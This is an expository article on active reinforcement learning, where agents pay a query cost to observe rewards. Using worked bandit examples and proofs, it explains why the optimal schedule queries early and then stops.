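# Why agents that pay to see their reward ask early and then stop

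## An agent that must pay to see its reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents, programs that choose actions and improve by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and it adjusts its later choices to collect as much total reward as possible. Textbook versions assume that the agent sees every reward for free. In active reinforcement learning (ARL), the agent must decide in each round whether to pay a fixed price, the query cost, to see the reward of its action.

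*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) introduces the problem with a medical trial in which doctors compare two treatments. The treatments are cheap, but having doctors evaluate whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 for each further patient. After 200 patients, the average results of the two treatments are almost equal, and the question is whether to continue the evaluations.

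The £1 million already spent on 200 evaluations can't be recovered, so it doesn't affect whether to pay for more. That depends on whether further evaluations could change which treatment the doctors give, how much later patients would gain from the change, and how many later patients there will be. If the treatments are almost equal, picking the worse one does little harm, and it is hard to justify paying to find out which it is. If only a handful of patients remain, even a sizeable difference may not be worth £5,000 per evaluation. At some point the evaluations should stop, but the usual mathematics of such trials has no term for their price.

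### Bandits, beliefs and regret

The trial is an example of a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". In a bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, called arms, without knowing their average rewards. Its choice does not affect its later options. For example, giving one patient the first treatment does not change the choices for the next patient. When choices do affect later options, as in chess, the standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which yields a reward and moves the agent to another state, possibly with some element of chance. A bandit is an MDP with a single state. The horizon, T, is the total number of rounds, and n is the number of rounds left. In the basic ARL problem the agent knows T from the start.

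The agent also needs a way to judge each arm from what it has seen. In the Bayesian approach, it starts with a prior, a set of probabilities over the possible environments, and revises it after each observation to get the posterior. For example, an arm might give a reward of 1 (a success) or 0 (a failure), with an unknown chance of success. A convenient prior for that chance is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a / (a + b). Each observed success adds 1 to a, and each observed failure adds 1 to b.

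Schulze and Evans give each arm of their test bandits a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which has mean 0.5. One success changes it to Beta(1.5, 0.5) and raises the mean to 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, while one failure would lower the mean to 0.25. A single observation has such a large effect because the prior is weak. Its two parameters add up to 1, so it carries about as much weight as one observation. A Beta(50, 50) prior also has mean 0.5, but one success would raise the mean only to about 0.505. Two agents with the same estimate can therefore differ greatly in how much they would learn from one observation, and so in how many times they should ask to see the reward.

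A policy specifies the agent's action after every possible history. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, minus query costs, under the agent's prior. A Bayes-optimal agent can still do badly if its prior is far from the truth.

### Paying for the reward

Krueger, Leike, Evans and Salvatier posed the problem in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), having first presented it at a workshop of the 2016 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. They started from the difficulty of writing down what people want. Nobody has a formula for good driving in a busy city or for a good conversation, and it may be easier to have a person watch the agent and score its actions as they happen. The person then only has to score the situations that actually come up, but that labour still costs money. Schulze and Evans were also concerned about human effort, and hoped that an agent that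 could already predict an action's reward would not need to ask a person for it.

Their definition adds one number to an MDP, the query cost c, which is greater than zero. The agent knows the possible states and actions, the horizon and c. It does not know the rewards, and in general it does not know how its actions move it between states. In each round t it picks a pair (i_t, a_t). The second member, a_t, is an ordinary action. The first, i_t, is 1 if the agent queries, that is, pays to see the reward of this action, and 0 if it does not. The environment generates a reward r_t in either case. The agent's return, the quantity that it tries to make large, is

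Return(T) = Σ (r_t − c · i_t), summed over the rounds t = 1, …, T.

This sum includes the reward r_t whether or not the agent queried, so rewards that the agent never sees still count in full. Suppose that an agent plays ten rounds with c = 0.5. It queries in the first three and sees rewards of 1, 0 and 1. It does not query in the other seven, and the arm succeeds in six of them. The return is 8 − 1.5 = 6.5, but the agent saw only 2 units of reward and could not calculate its return.

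A reward counts even when the agent does not see it, which fits the cases that motivate the problem. A patient who recovers has recovered whether or not a doctor wrote an evaluation. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent no longer observes any reward, but its task is unchanged because the supervisor would give the same rewards if present. The paper uses a later and more general model than ARL. In that model, the agent may never be able to see some rewards, whereas in ARL it can always see the current reward by paying. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives a small example from the same wider family of models. An agent can switch the monitoring of its rewards on or off with a button, and it loses reward while monitoring is on. Its best policy is to walk to the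 rewarding cell with monitoring off and collect a reward that it does not observe.

A query therefore gives the agent only information. It lowers that round's return by exactly c compared with taking the same action without querying, so any benefit has to come from better choices in later rounds. In an ordinary bandit, the agent learns something from every pull, so it never has to decide whether to query.

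For bandits, Krueger and colleagues measure performance by regret, the reward lost relative to always choosing the best arm, plus the query costs paid. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm, then

Regret(T) = E[ Σ (μ* − r_t + c · i_t) ],

where E means the expected value. One of the bandits on which Schulze and Evans tested their programs had two arms with success chances of 0.2 and 0.8, and a query cost of 0.5. There, pulling the better arm without a query adds no regret. Pulling it with a query adds 0.5. Pulling the worse arm with a query adds 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so a look at the worse arm costs more than twice as much as a look at the better one. The benchmark is an agent that knows the best arm already and has no reason to pay, which is why a learner that needs to query always falls short of it. The benchmark's own reward does not depend on what the learner does, so a policy that maximises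 expected return under a prior also minimises regret averaged over that prior. Regret is still a useful second measure, because one can also ask how large it gets in a particular bandit, or in the worst one, without choosing any prior.

If c is very large compared with the rewards at stake, the agent should never query and should choose whatever looks best under its prior. If c is tiny, it can query every time and use a standard reinforcement-learning method. The problem is difficult when c falls between these extremes.

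Krueger and colleagues acknowledge making two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the answer to a query arrives immediately. Keeping a person ready to score actions at any moment is expensive, and a fast agent may act many times before a person can react. The assumption also fits the medical trial poorly, since a doctor may have to wait months to see whether a treatment worked. The second is that the agent can ask only about its current action, not past or imagined ones. They think this is natural when the person can see features of the situation that are missing from the agent's description, because the person then has to judge the real case as it occurs. When the agent's description is complete, the restriction is harder to defend, and an agent without it could ask about an action without taking it.

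The practical motive has grown stronger since 2016. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with costly reward observations*, studied the bandit version with content moderation in mind, where reliable labels are expensive. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, note that language models can easily produce billions of words or word fragments during training, while reliable human feedback on them remains costly. They also mention drug design, where a program can propose billions of molecules but testing a single one takes weeks of laboratory work and thousands of dollars. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, add that the price of feedback often varies, since a person can check a short factual answer cheaply but a long mathematical derivation or a legal argument may need an expert. Their version of the problem lets c differ from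 arm to arm, while the basic version keeps it the same for every arm and every round.

### The finding

In a bandit whose arms keep the same reward distributions over time, the best plan is to query in every round up to some point and then never again. That point depends on the query cost, the number of rounds, the agent's prior and the rewards it has already seen.

Krueger and colleagues stated in 2016 that the agent should make all its queries at the start, because a round without a query leaves it with the same information and less time to use it. Schur and colleagues later proved that for any policy, there is a query-then-stop policy whose expected regret is no larger in any bandit of this kind. Other schedules may tie with the best one, and the agent may make no queries at all if c is too high for any query to be worthwhile.

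The proof by Schur and colleagues uses no prior. A prior matters when an agent decides how long to keep asking, and agents with different priors can reasonably stop at very different times in the same bandit. There may be good reason to doubt a particular stopping point, but that doesn't affect the claim that the agent should make its queries at the beginning.

### Neighbouring problems

Several other lines of research study learners that must pay for or ration their observations. They are easy to confuse with ARL, but they differ from it in ways that affect both the shape and the length of the querying period.

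The name comes from active learning, an older method in which an algorithm picks the data points that a person should label. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the basic rule is to ask about the points where current predictions are least confident. The aim is an accurate model from few labels. An ARL agent wants reward, so accuracy is worth paying for only where it changes what the agent does. Suppose one arm's average reward is certainly between 0.85 and 0.95, and another's could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6. Active learning would spend its labels on the second arm, where the uncertainty is larger. The ARL agent should never query that arm, because no answer could make it the better choice, and the agent would have to pull it to ask, losing reward as well as c. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* combines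 the two ideas in one system. It replaces costly rewards with a neural network's predictions and uses active learning to correct for the shift in states and rewards during training.

In a second family the agent pays to observe its state. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, give the example of a doctor deciding which tests to order for a suspicious skin blemish. Their agent sees its rewards without paying but pays to measure the state. As its model of how the states change improves, it measures less and relies more on the model. This works less well when chance plays a large part in those changes. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, study a health app that must choose when to send its users a survey, and they contrast this problem with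 ARL. In ARL, where rewards are hidden, each observation sharpens an estimate of a fixed average, so the need to observe fades to zero and the agent can stop early. When the state is hidden, the agent may have to keep observing even if it knows exactly how states tend to change, since a user's mood last Tuesday does not determine their mood today.

*Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2021) studies the most closely related setting, which replaces the query cost with a hard cap. The learner may make at most B reward queries, and the queries do not reduce its return. The paper's example is a recommendation service that annoys its users if it asks for ratings too often. For plain bandits, the paper proves that a learner with a known horizon and a fixed cap can make all B queries in the first B rounds without increasing its expected regret.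 This is the same pattern of querying early and then stopping as in ARL.

When queries are capped, the learner gains nothing by leaving any unused, and *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) criticises the capped algorithm for wastefully using up its whole budget. The paper also mentions a model in which the game ends when the budget runs out. In ARL, the game continues after the last query, and the agent uses the remaining rounds to earn back what it spent. The number of queries isn't fixed in advance, so the agent decides how long to keep querying by comparing the price c of the next query with what that query would gain it over the remaining rounds.

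## What one query is worth

A query can be worth its cost only if some answer would lead the agent to choose differently later. Decision theory measures this benefit with the expected value of sample information (EVSI), which is the expected reward when the agent chooses after seeing a sample, minus the expected reward when it chooses without one. According to Krueger and colleagues, an optimal agent in ARL queries an action if the EVSI of its reward is greater than the query cost c.

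The calculation is simplest for an agent that makes one query and then commits to a single arm. Let μ_a be the agent's estimate of arm a's average reward, and let m be the highest of its current estimates. The answer changes the estimate for the queried arm, so the highest estimate becomes some new number m′. With n rounds left, including the present one, the agent can use the answer in n − 1 of them, so

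EVSI = (n − 1) × (E[m′] − m).

If the agent queries an arm that currently looks worse than the best one, it also gives up m − μ_a in the present round. The single query is worthwhile if

(n − 1) × (E[m′] − m) > c + (m − μ_a).

EVSI is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer. It is zero if the same arm has the highest estimated mean whatever the answer is. On average, an answer doesn't change the estimate. For example, an arm with a Beta(1,1) prior has a mean of 0.5, which rises to 2/3 after a success and falls to 1/3 after a failure. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 0.5. The agent gains only because it can keep the arm after a good answer and drop it after a bad one.

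### A safe arm and a new arm

Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. A new arm gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. Both arms have an expected reward of 0.5, so an agent that never queries expects a total reward of 0.5n over n rounds, whichever arm it pulls.

Now suppose that the agent queries the new arm in the first round. It expects 0.5 − c in that round. Half the time it finds that the arm pays 1 and pulls it in all the remaining rounds. Otherwise it returns to the safe arm and gets 0.5 each time. The average over the two cases is 0.75 per round, so its total is 0.5 − c + 0.75(n − 1). Subtracting 0.5n gives the advantage over never querying:

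0.25(n − 1) − c.

With c = 0.5, the query breaks even at n = 3 and is worth making from n = 4.

Each round the agent waits before querying lowers the query's value by 0.25, because the agent has one fewer round in which to use the answer. With n = 10 and c = 0.5, a query is worth 1.75 in the first round and 1.25 in the third. With n = 4, it is worth 0.25 in the first round, breaks even in the second, and loses 0.25 in the third. The agent gains no information by waiting, since it knows no more about the new arm in the third round than in the first. Delay never helps in a bandit whose arms keep the same reward distributions.

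One answer settles everything in this example, but most arms are noisier, so one answer is worth less. Suppose the new arm gives a success or a failure, and the agent has a Beta(a, a) prior for the unknown chance of success. One success raises the estimate from 0.5 to (a + 1)/(2a + 1), an increase of 0.5/(2a + 1). The agent sees a success half the time, so it gains 0.25/(2a + 1) per later round on average. With c = 0.5, a single query is worth making from n = 6 under a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior and from n = 8 under a Beta(1, 1) prior. Under the stronger Beta(50, 50) prior, it isn't worth making until n = 204.

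### Why looking one query ahead fails

The single-query calculation works well there because the two arms start with equal estimated rewards, so any answer is enough to decide the choice. It can fail badly if one arm starts with a higher estimate.

Suppose a known arm gives an average reward of 0.7, and a new arm gives a success or a failure, with a uniform Beta(1,1) prior on its success rate. If the agent queries the new arm once and sees a success, its estimate rises to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so it would go back to the known arm. It would do the same after a failure. Since neither result changes its choice, the EVSI of a single query is exactly zero, however many rounds remain. An agent that only looks one query ahead will therefore never try the new arm.

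Two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 3/4, above the 0.7 per round expected from the known arm. With c = 0.1, one plan is to query the new arm in the first round and return to the known arm for good after a failure. After a success, the agent queries again in the second round. If it sees another success, it commits to the new arm, and otherwise it returns to the known arm. The baseline for comparison is an agent that always pulls the known arm.

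In the first round, the agent expects a reward of 0.5 and pays 0.1, which leaves it 0.3 behind.

The agent makes the second query only if the first answer was a success, which has a chance of 1/2. The new arm's expected reward is then 2/3, so after subtracting 0.1 for the query, the agent expects 2/3 − 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.133 relative to the known arm. Multiplied by the chance of 1/2, this is an expected loss of 0.067.

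The chance of a second success after the first is 2/3, so the chance of two successes is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. In that case the agent gains 0.75 − 0.7 = 0.05 in each of the remaining n − 2 rounds, which adds (n − 2)/60 on average. In every other case the agent is back on the known arm, where it neither gains nor loses. The total advantage is

−0.3 − 0.067 + (n − 2)/60 = (n − 24)/60.

The plan breaks even at n = 24 and beats never querying from n = 25 onward. Over a million rounds, the agent that looks only one query ahead gives up more than 16,000 units of reward.

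The threshold of 25 applies only to this plan, and a longer plan does better. After two successes, the new arm is the agent's best arm, so a third query costs only c. It has a 1/4 chance of showing a failure, which would lower the arm's estimate to 0.6 and send the agent back to the known arm. A success would raise the estimate to 0.8, so the third query raises the expected reward in each later round from 0.75 to 0.775. If the agent includes it in its plan, querying beats never querying when n is at least 19.

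If there are too few rounds, no plan that includes a query can work. Suppose one query revealed the new arm's exact success rate. That rate has a 0.3 chance of being above 0.7, and when it is, it exceeds 0.7 by 0.15 on average, so perfect knowledge would add an average of 0.045 per later round. The first query still leaves the agent 0.3 behind. With seven rounds, perfect knowledge would recover at most 6 × 0.045 = 0.27, which is less than 0.3. So the agent should never query when n is 7 or less. It should certainly query when n is 19 or more.

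In this example, the value of several answers grows as follows. The middle column lists the results that would make the agent prefer the new arm.

| Answers seen | Results that change the choice | Gain per later round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 2 successes | 0.017 |
| 3 | 3 successes | 0.025 |
| 4 | 4 successes | 0.027 |
| 5 | 4 or 5 successes | 0.029 |
| Unlimited | a success rate above 0.7 | 0.045 |

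The first answer is worth nothing alone, the second is worth the most, and later ones tend to add less. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) calls this pattern an S-curve and says it is almost guaranteed when an experiment can only succeed or fail. The paper compares relying on one such experiment to judging a baseball player's hitting from one at bat. It recommends valuing several repetitions together, because the value of a single one gives very little guidance on an S-curve.

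The economists Radner and Stiglitz made a similar point in 1984, that information may not have diminishing returns because a small amount may not change a person's beliefs enough to affect a decision. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) argues that this depends on how one measures the amount of information, and that under a natural measure the first small amount has some value in any non-trivial decision. That doesn't help an ARL agent, because it must buy information one reward at a time, and one reward may be too little to change its decision.

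*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* also shows that when an agent has a limited number of observations and many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some alternatives completely than to spread the observations equally. Suppose the example above had two new arms, each with a Beta(1,1) prior, and the agent could make only two queries. If it queried each new arm once, neither could overtake the known arm, but querying one of them twice would gain 0.017 per later round.

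Looking only one query ahead can make an agent query too little, but not too much. If one query followed by commitment beats never querying, the best plan must include a query, because it is at least as good. But if one query looks worthless, the best plan may still include several. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, prove the corresponding result for a program that gives up some reward for each simulation it runs before choosing an action. Whenever the one-step rule runs another simulation, the optimal rule does too. The one-step rule tends to stop too early because it often takes more than one result to change a decision. Krueger and colleagues criticize one-step rules in ARL for the same reason.

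The correct EVSI must therefore count everything the agent could do after the answer, including making further queries. For arms that give a success or a failure, an agent can calculate this exactly by working backwards from the last round through every set of beliefs it might hold. Krueger and colleagues put the number of such sets on the order of n^(2K), where K is the number of arms. That is about 100 million for two arms and 100 rounds, and 100 million times that for four arms, so they consider the exact calculation infeasible in practice. They could estimate the value of several queries in a row for rewards that follow a bell curve, but knew of no efficient way to do so for success-or-failure rewards.

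### Why standard exploration methods never query

Reinforcement learning has several well-tested methods for deciding when to try an uncertain action, but Schulze and Evans explain why the most common ones fail completely when applied to queries.

One method is optimism. The agent adds a bonus to its estimate for any arm it knows little about, then chooses the best action as if the raised estimates were true. In an ordinary bandit this works because pulling an uncertain arm produces an observation, which shrinks the bonus. In ARL, the agent must also decide whether to query. It treats the raised estimates as true for this decision too, so it has no reason to query and never does.

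The result can be worse than not exploring at all. In the example with the known arm at 0.7, if the bonus for the new arm is 0.3, the agent values the new arm at 0.8 and pulls it without querying. It sees no reward, so the bonus stays at 0.3 and the agent pulls the new arm again in every later round. By the agent's own prior, the expected reward in each of these rounds is 0.2 lower than if it had pulled the known arm. In an ordinary bandit, the agent would see the rewards and correct its mistake.

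Another method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one possible environment at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best there. The drawn environment has fixed average rewards, so paying c for a query would again gain nothing there. In the same example, the agent draws the new arm's success rate from the Beta(1,1) prior. With probability 0.3 the rate is above 0.7, and the agent pulls the new arm without querying. Its beliefs don't change, so the probability stays at 0.3 and the agent loses an average of 0.06 per round for as long as it runs.

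Both methods are still useful for picking which arm to query. Tucker and colleagues show that an agent can use either one and come close to the best achievable regret if a separate rule sets how many early rounds it queries in.

Agents that learn action values fail in a different way, by learning to avoid queries. Such an agent estimates the long-run reward of each action from experience, and usually explores by taking a random action now and then. In ARL, pulling an arm with a query and pulling it without one are two different actions. Both produce the same reward and leave the agent in the same state, but querying subtracts the query cost c, so its true value is always lower by c. In Schulze and Evans's bandit with success chances of 0.2 and 0.8 and a query cost of 0.5, pulling the better arm is worth 0.8 without a query and 0.3 with one. For the worse arm, the values are 0.2 and −0.3.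 The better the agent learns these values, the more consistently it avoids querying. It may still query when it explores at random, but those queries would be scattered over time instead of concentrated in the early rounds, when the answers are most useful.

The values of 0.8 and 0.3 are correct as average payoffs, but they leave out what the agent would learn. We can include this by making the agent's beliefs part of its state. In the example with the known arm, pulling the new arm and querying moves the agent from Beta(1,1) to either Beta(2,1) or Beta(1,2), while pulling it without querying leaves the agent at Beta(1,1). A planner that looks enough rounds ahead can then find that the query is worth making. Schulze and Evans built their tree-search programs on this formulation.

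### Why no separate score for each arm can be optimal

A simpler approach would be to score each arm using only what the agent has seen from that arm, and always pick the arm with the highest score. A theorem by John Gittins guarantees that there is a score that makes this approach optimal in ordinary bandits where the arms are independent and each later round counts for a fixed fraction less than the one before. Krueger and colleagues point out that no such score exists for ARL, because the choice between querying two arms can depend on the value of a third.

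This comes from an example by Hay and colleagues. An agent must choose one of three actions, once. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chance in each case. The third has a known value, λ. Before choosing, the agent can find out the value of the first action, the second or both. Each value it finds out reduces its reward by 0.2.

Suppose λ = 0. If the agent chooses without looking, it takes the second action, which is worth 1 on average. If it looks at the first action, it finds 1.5 half the time and takes it, and otherwise takes the second action, for an average of 1.25 − 0.2 = 1.05. If it looks at the second action, it finds 1.75 half the time and takes it. If it finds 0.25 instead, it does best to look at the first action too, for an average of (1.5 + 0.25)/2 − 0.2 = 0.675. Starting with the second action is therefore worth (1.75 + 0.675)/2 − 0.2, or about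 1.01, on average. So the agent should look at the first action.

When λ = 1, the third action becomes a decent fallback, which raises the value of both looks, but by different amounts. If the agent looks at the first action and finds −1.5, it does best to look at the second as well and take the third if the result is poor. Starting with the first action averages about 1.14. If the agent looks at the second action first and finds 0.25, it checks the first and again has the third to fall back on. Starting with the second action averages 1.20, so the agent should look at that one first.

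The first two actions are the same in both cases, so a score based only on each action's own record would rank them in the same order both times. That ranking would be wrong in one of the cases.

Hay and colleagues' example carries over to a long bandit with a high query cost, although their agent makes a single choice and earns nothing while it looks, whereas an ARL agent earns a reward in every round. Suppose that each arm gives the same reward every time, that there are 1,000 rounds, and that c = 200. With λ = 0, querying the first arm at the start yields a total of about 1,050, and querying the second yields about 1,012. With λ = 1, the totals are about 1,138 and 1,200. The rewards from the one or two rounds that the agent spends querying shift these totals by only a few units, too little to change the order in either case.

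## Why the best schedule queries first and then stops

Krueger and colleagues argue that the best schedule queries first and then stops because information can only lose value during a round without a query. An agent that is right not to query now will therefore be right not to query later.

This leaves out the reward from the round in which the agent waits. An agent that waits still pulls the arm that looks best and collects its reward, while an agent that queries a worse-looking arm gives up part of that reward and also pays c. But the agent that queries at once gets an extra round at the end, and the average reward from that round is at least as high as what the other agent gets by waiting.

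### Moving the queries forward

Suppose an agent with n rounds left intends to pull some arm now without querying, then follow a plan P for the other n − 1 rounds. P includes at least one query and can depend on the answers.

A second agent with the same beliefs starts P immediately. An agent learns nothing from an unqueried pull, and the arms don't change, so P has the same expected reward and the same expected query costs whether it starts now or a round later. P lasts n − 1 rounds, so the second agent has one round left at the end. In that round it pulls the arm that looks best by then, without querying.

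The two agents therefore differ in only one round. The waiting agent has its spare round at the start and can expect at most m from it, the highest of its current estimates. The other agent has its spare round at the end and can expect m′, the highest estimate after all of P's answers. On average, m′ is at least m, because the answers leave the estimate for the arm that looks best at the start at m on average, and the agent switches only if another arm looks better. So starting P at once is at least as good as waiting.

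In the safe-arm example from the last section, the safe arm always gives 0.5, the new arm gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, there are ten rounds, and c = 0.5. An agent that waits one round before querying expects 0.5 in the first round, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the second, and 0.75 in each of the other eight, for a total of 6.5. An agent that queries in the first round expects 0 in that round and 0.75 in each of the other nine, for a total of 6.75. Querying first gains 0.25 because it replaces a round before the query, where the agent expects 0.5, with a round after it, where the agent expects 0.75.

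If c is greater than zero, waiting to start P is strictly worse than the better of starting it now and never running it. If no answer from P could make the agent prefer a different arm, m′ equals m on average, so the queries gain nothing and the agent should never make them. If some answer would change its preference, m′ is greater than m on average, and the agent should start P now. So under the agent's own prior, a schedule with a gap can tie with the best one only if c is zero.

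A plan may have several gaps, and the gaps may depend on the answers, so we work backwards from the last round. With one round left, a query is useless because there is no later choice to improve. Suppose that the best plan for n − 1 rounds is to query for a while and then stop, whatever the agent believes at that point. With n rounds left, if the agent queries now and then follows such a plan, its queries form an unbroken run. If it doesn't query now and would make no queries later, the schedule already has the right form. If it would make some later, it should start that plan immediately and move the unqueried round to the end, which also gives an unbroken run. The best plan for n rounds therefore has the same form, and by induction this holds for any horizon.

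Krueger and colleagues note that a bandit agent should pull an arm it believes is worse only if it will query the reward, because otherwise it has no reason to choose that arm. After the last query, the agent's beliefs no longer change, so it should keep pulling the arm it believes is best for all the remaining rounds.

### A proof that needs no prior

The shifting argument compares expected rewards under the agent's prior. Schur and colleagues instead compare expected regret in the actual bandit, and their result holds for any bandit with stationary rewards.

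The argument starts from an arbitrary policy A, which may choose at random, query at any time, and use everything that has happened so far, including its own unqueried pulls. It then constructs a policy A′ that queries in every round up to some point, then never queries again and pulls a single arm from then on. The choices A′ makes depend only on the rewards it has queried and its own random draws.

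A′ works by running a copy of A inside itself, as follows.

1. The copy chooses an arm for its next round and decides whether to query.
2. If the copy queries, A′ spends a real round pulling that arm, pays for the reward, and passes the reward to the copy.
3. If the copy doesn't query, A′ spends no real round. It tells the copy that the round has passed without a reward being visible, and adds the arm to a list.
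4. Once the copy has gone through all T rounds, A′ draws one arm at random from the list and pulls it, without queries, in all the real rounds that are left. An arm that appears three times on the list is three times as likely to come up as an arm that appears once.

The copy receives the same kind of information that A would, because the reward distributions don't change over time and A sees no rewards in rounds it doesn't query. So A′ queries the same arms as A, the same number of times, with the same chances of each answer. On average, its query costs and the reward it loses in queried rounds are also the same.

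The list has one entry for each round A′ has left. If A would have lost a total of 3 units of reward over its unqueried rounds, an arm drawn at random from the list loses an average of 3 divided by the number of those rounds each time it is played. A′ plays that arm for the same number of rounds, so it also loses 3 on average, and its regret equals A's.

For example, suppose there are ten rounds, c = 0.5, and the arms have success chances of 0.2 and 0.8. Policy A pulls the first arm without querying in rounds 1 and 2. It queries the first arm in round 3 and the second arm in round 4. If it sees a failure from the first arm and a success from the second, it pulls the second arm for the last six rounds. Otherwise it pulls the first arm.

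A′ makes its two queries in rounds 1 and 2. Suppose the answers favour the second arm, so that the list for A′ has the first arm twice and the second arm six times. In its unqueried rounds, A loses 0.6 twice, or 1.2 in total. A′ has a 1/4 chance of drawing the first arm, which it would then play in all eight remaining rounds, losing 8 × 0.6 = 4.8. Otherwise it loses nothing, so its average loss is 4.8 / 4 = 1.2, the same as A's.

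A′ would still query first and then stop, with the same expected regret, if it worked through its list in order instead of drawing from it at random. The random draw makes A′ settle on one arm, but it also makes the outcome more variable. In the example, A loses 1.2 for certain, while A′ loses either 4.8 or nothing. The proof concerns only expected regret, so it doesn't help someone who wants to avoid the worst outcomes.

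A′ draws an arm at random, although picking the arm that the answers favour would reduce expected regret by about 0.77 in the example. Schur and colleagues need a policy that is no worse than A in every single bandit, and trusting the answers is slightly worse in some. If the success chances are swapped, to 0.8 and 0.2, the answers favour the wrong arm with probability 0.04. When they do, A′ still has a 1/4 chance of drawing the right arm, while an agent that trusts the answers has none. Trusting them therefore raises expected regret in that bandit by about 0.05. An agent with a prior can accept this small loss. If it considers the two cases equally likely, trusting the answers reduces its expected regret by 0.36 on average.

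Their proof also works when the query cost differs between arms, because A′ queries each arm as often as A does and so has the same total query cost. It works, too, when the arms are related, so that the reward of one reveals something about the others. The shifting argument also holds in both cases, because it moves a whole plan forward without changing which arms the agent queries.

### What the proofs assume

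Both proofs rely on four conditions:

- Each arm's rewards follow the same distribution in every round. A query that the agent moves to an earlier round must have the same chances of each answer. If the rewards drift, old answers go out of date and the agent may need to ask again.
- A round without a query reveals nothing. Otherwise the agent could have a reason to let a round pass. Agents that move between states, or that see details of each user, do learn something in such rounds.
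- The price of querying a given arm doesn't change over time.
- The agent knows how many rounds are left, or it discounts later rounds at a steady rate.

The second condition includes Krueger and colleagues' simplifying assumption that answers arrive immediately. When answers come late, an agent can receive the answer to an earlier query in a round where it makes no query.

In the last section's example, the known arm has a mean reward of 0.7, the new arm has a uniform Beta(1,1) prior, and c = 0.1. Suppose there are 100 rounds and each answer arrives five rounds late. If the agent queries the new arm in rounds 1 and 2, it loses 0.6 on average compared with playing the known arm, and it can use both answers from round 8. Two successes have a probability of 1/3 and are worth 0.05 in each later round, so the agent gains 93/60 − 0.6 = 0.95 over never querying. If it instead queries once, plays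 the known arm until the answer arrives, and queries again in round 7 only after a success, it can use the second answer from round 13 and gains 88/60 − 0.367 = 1.10. Waiting delays the second answer, but half the time the first answer is a failure and the agent avoids a pointless second query.

Doctors running a medical trial with slow results could likewise evaluate one group of patients, wait for the results, and then decide whether to evaluate another.

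### When the price changes

In the safe-arm example, the agent loses 0.25 for each round it delays, so waiting k rounds is better than querying now if the price of a query falls by more than 0.25k in that time.

Suppose there are ten rounds and the price of a query is 2 in the first three rounds and 1 afterwards. A query in the first round is worth 0.25 × 9 − 2 = 0.25. A query in the fourth is worth 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 0.5, so the agent should wait. Waiting loses 0.75 of the query's benefit but lowers the price by 1. If the price fell only to 1.5, a query in the fourth round would be worth nothing and the agent should query at the start.

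As long as a query remains worth making, the number of rounds left doesn't affect this comparison. An agent with a thousand rounds left also loses 0.25 for each round it waits. If the price drops by 0.3 every round, the agent should wait until the price stops falling that fast.

For a longer plan, the loss from starting one round late is the difference between m′ and m, averaged over the possible answers. The agent should wait only if it expects to save more than that in total on the plan's queries. The result still holds if the price rises, because both proofs only move queries to earlier rounds, where they would cost the same or less. The third condition could therefore require only that the price never falls.

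A temporary increase in the query price can split the querying into two stretches. In the example with the known arm at 0.7, suppose that there are 100 rounds and a query costs 0.1, except in rounds 2 and 3, when the person who judges the rewards is busy and charges 5. The agent should query the new arm in round 1, since the price is no lower later and an early answer is more useful. Suppose it sees a success. Even perfect knowledge of the new arm would now raise the agent's expected reward by only about 0.08 per round. Waiting two rounds therefore loses at most 0.16 in expected reward and saves at least 4.9 in query costs. So the agent should return to the known arm for two rounds and start querying again in round 4.

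To deal with the cost of keeping a person on call, Krueger and colleagues suggest letting that person set the price of a query according to the situation. This would make the model more realistic, but the agent could no longer assume that it should make all its queries at the start.

### Discounting and uncertain endings

Many problems have no fixed last round. The usual model then multiplies each round's rewards and costs by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, once for every earlier round. With δ = 0.9, a reward counts for 0.9 of its value if it comes one round later and 0.81 if it comes two rounds later.

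The shifting argument needs a spare round at the end, which doesn't exist here, but a different comparison works. Let V be the value of starting plan P now, and let S be the value of pulling the best-looking arm forever without querying. Each round of that is worth m, so S = m / (1 − δ). An agent that pulls the best-looking arm once and then starts P expects

m + δV = (1 − δ)S + δV.

This is a weighted average of S and V, so it can't be greater than both. If V is larger, the agent should start P immediately, and if S is larger, it should never query. In the safe-arm example with c = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, later rounds have a total weight of 9, so a query in the first round gains 0.25 × 9 − 0.5 = 1.75. Waiting a round reduces the gain to 0.9 × 1.75 = 1.575.

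The same calculation applies to some problems where the number of rounds is uncertain. If each round has the same 10% chance of being the last, the expected total reward is the same as with δ = 0.9, and the agent should still query first and then stop.

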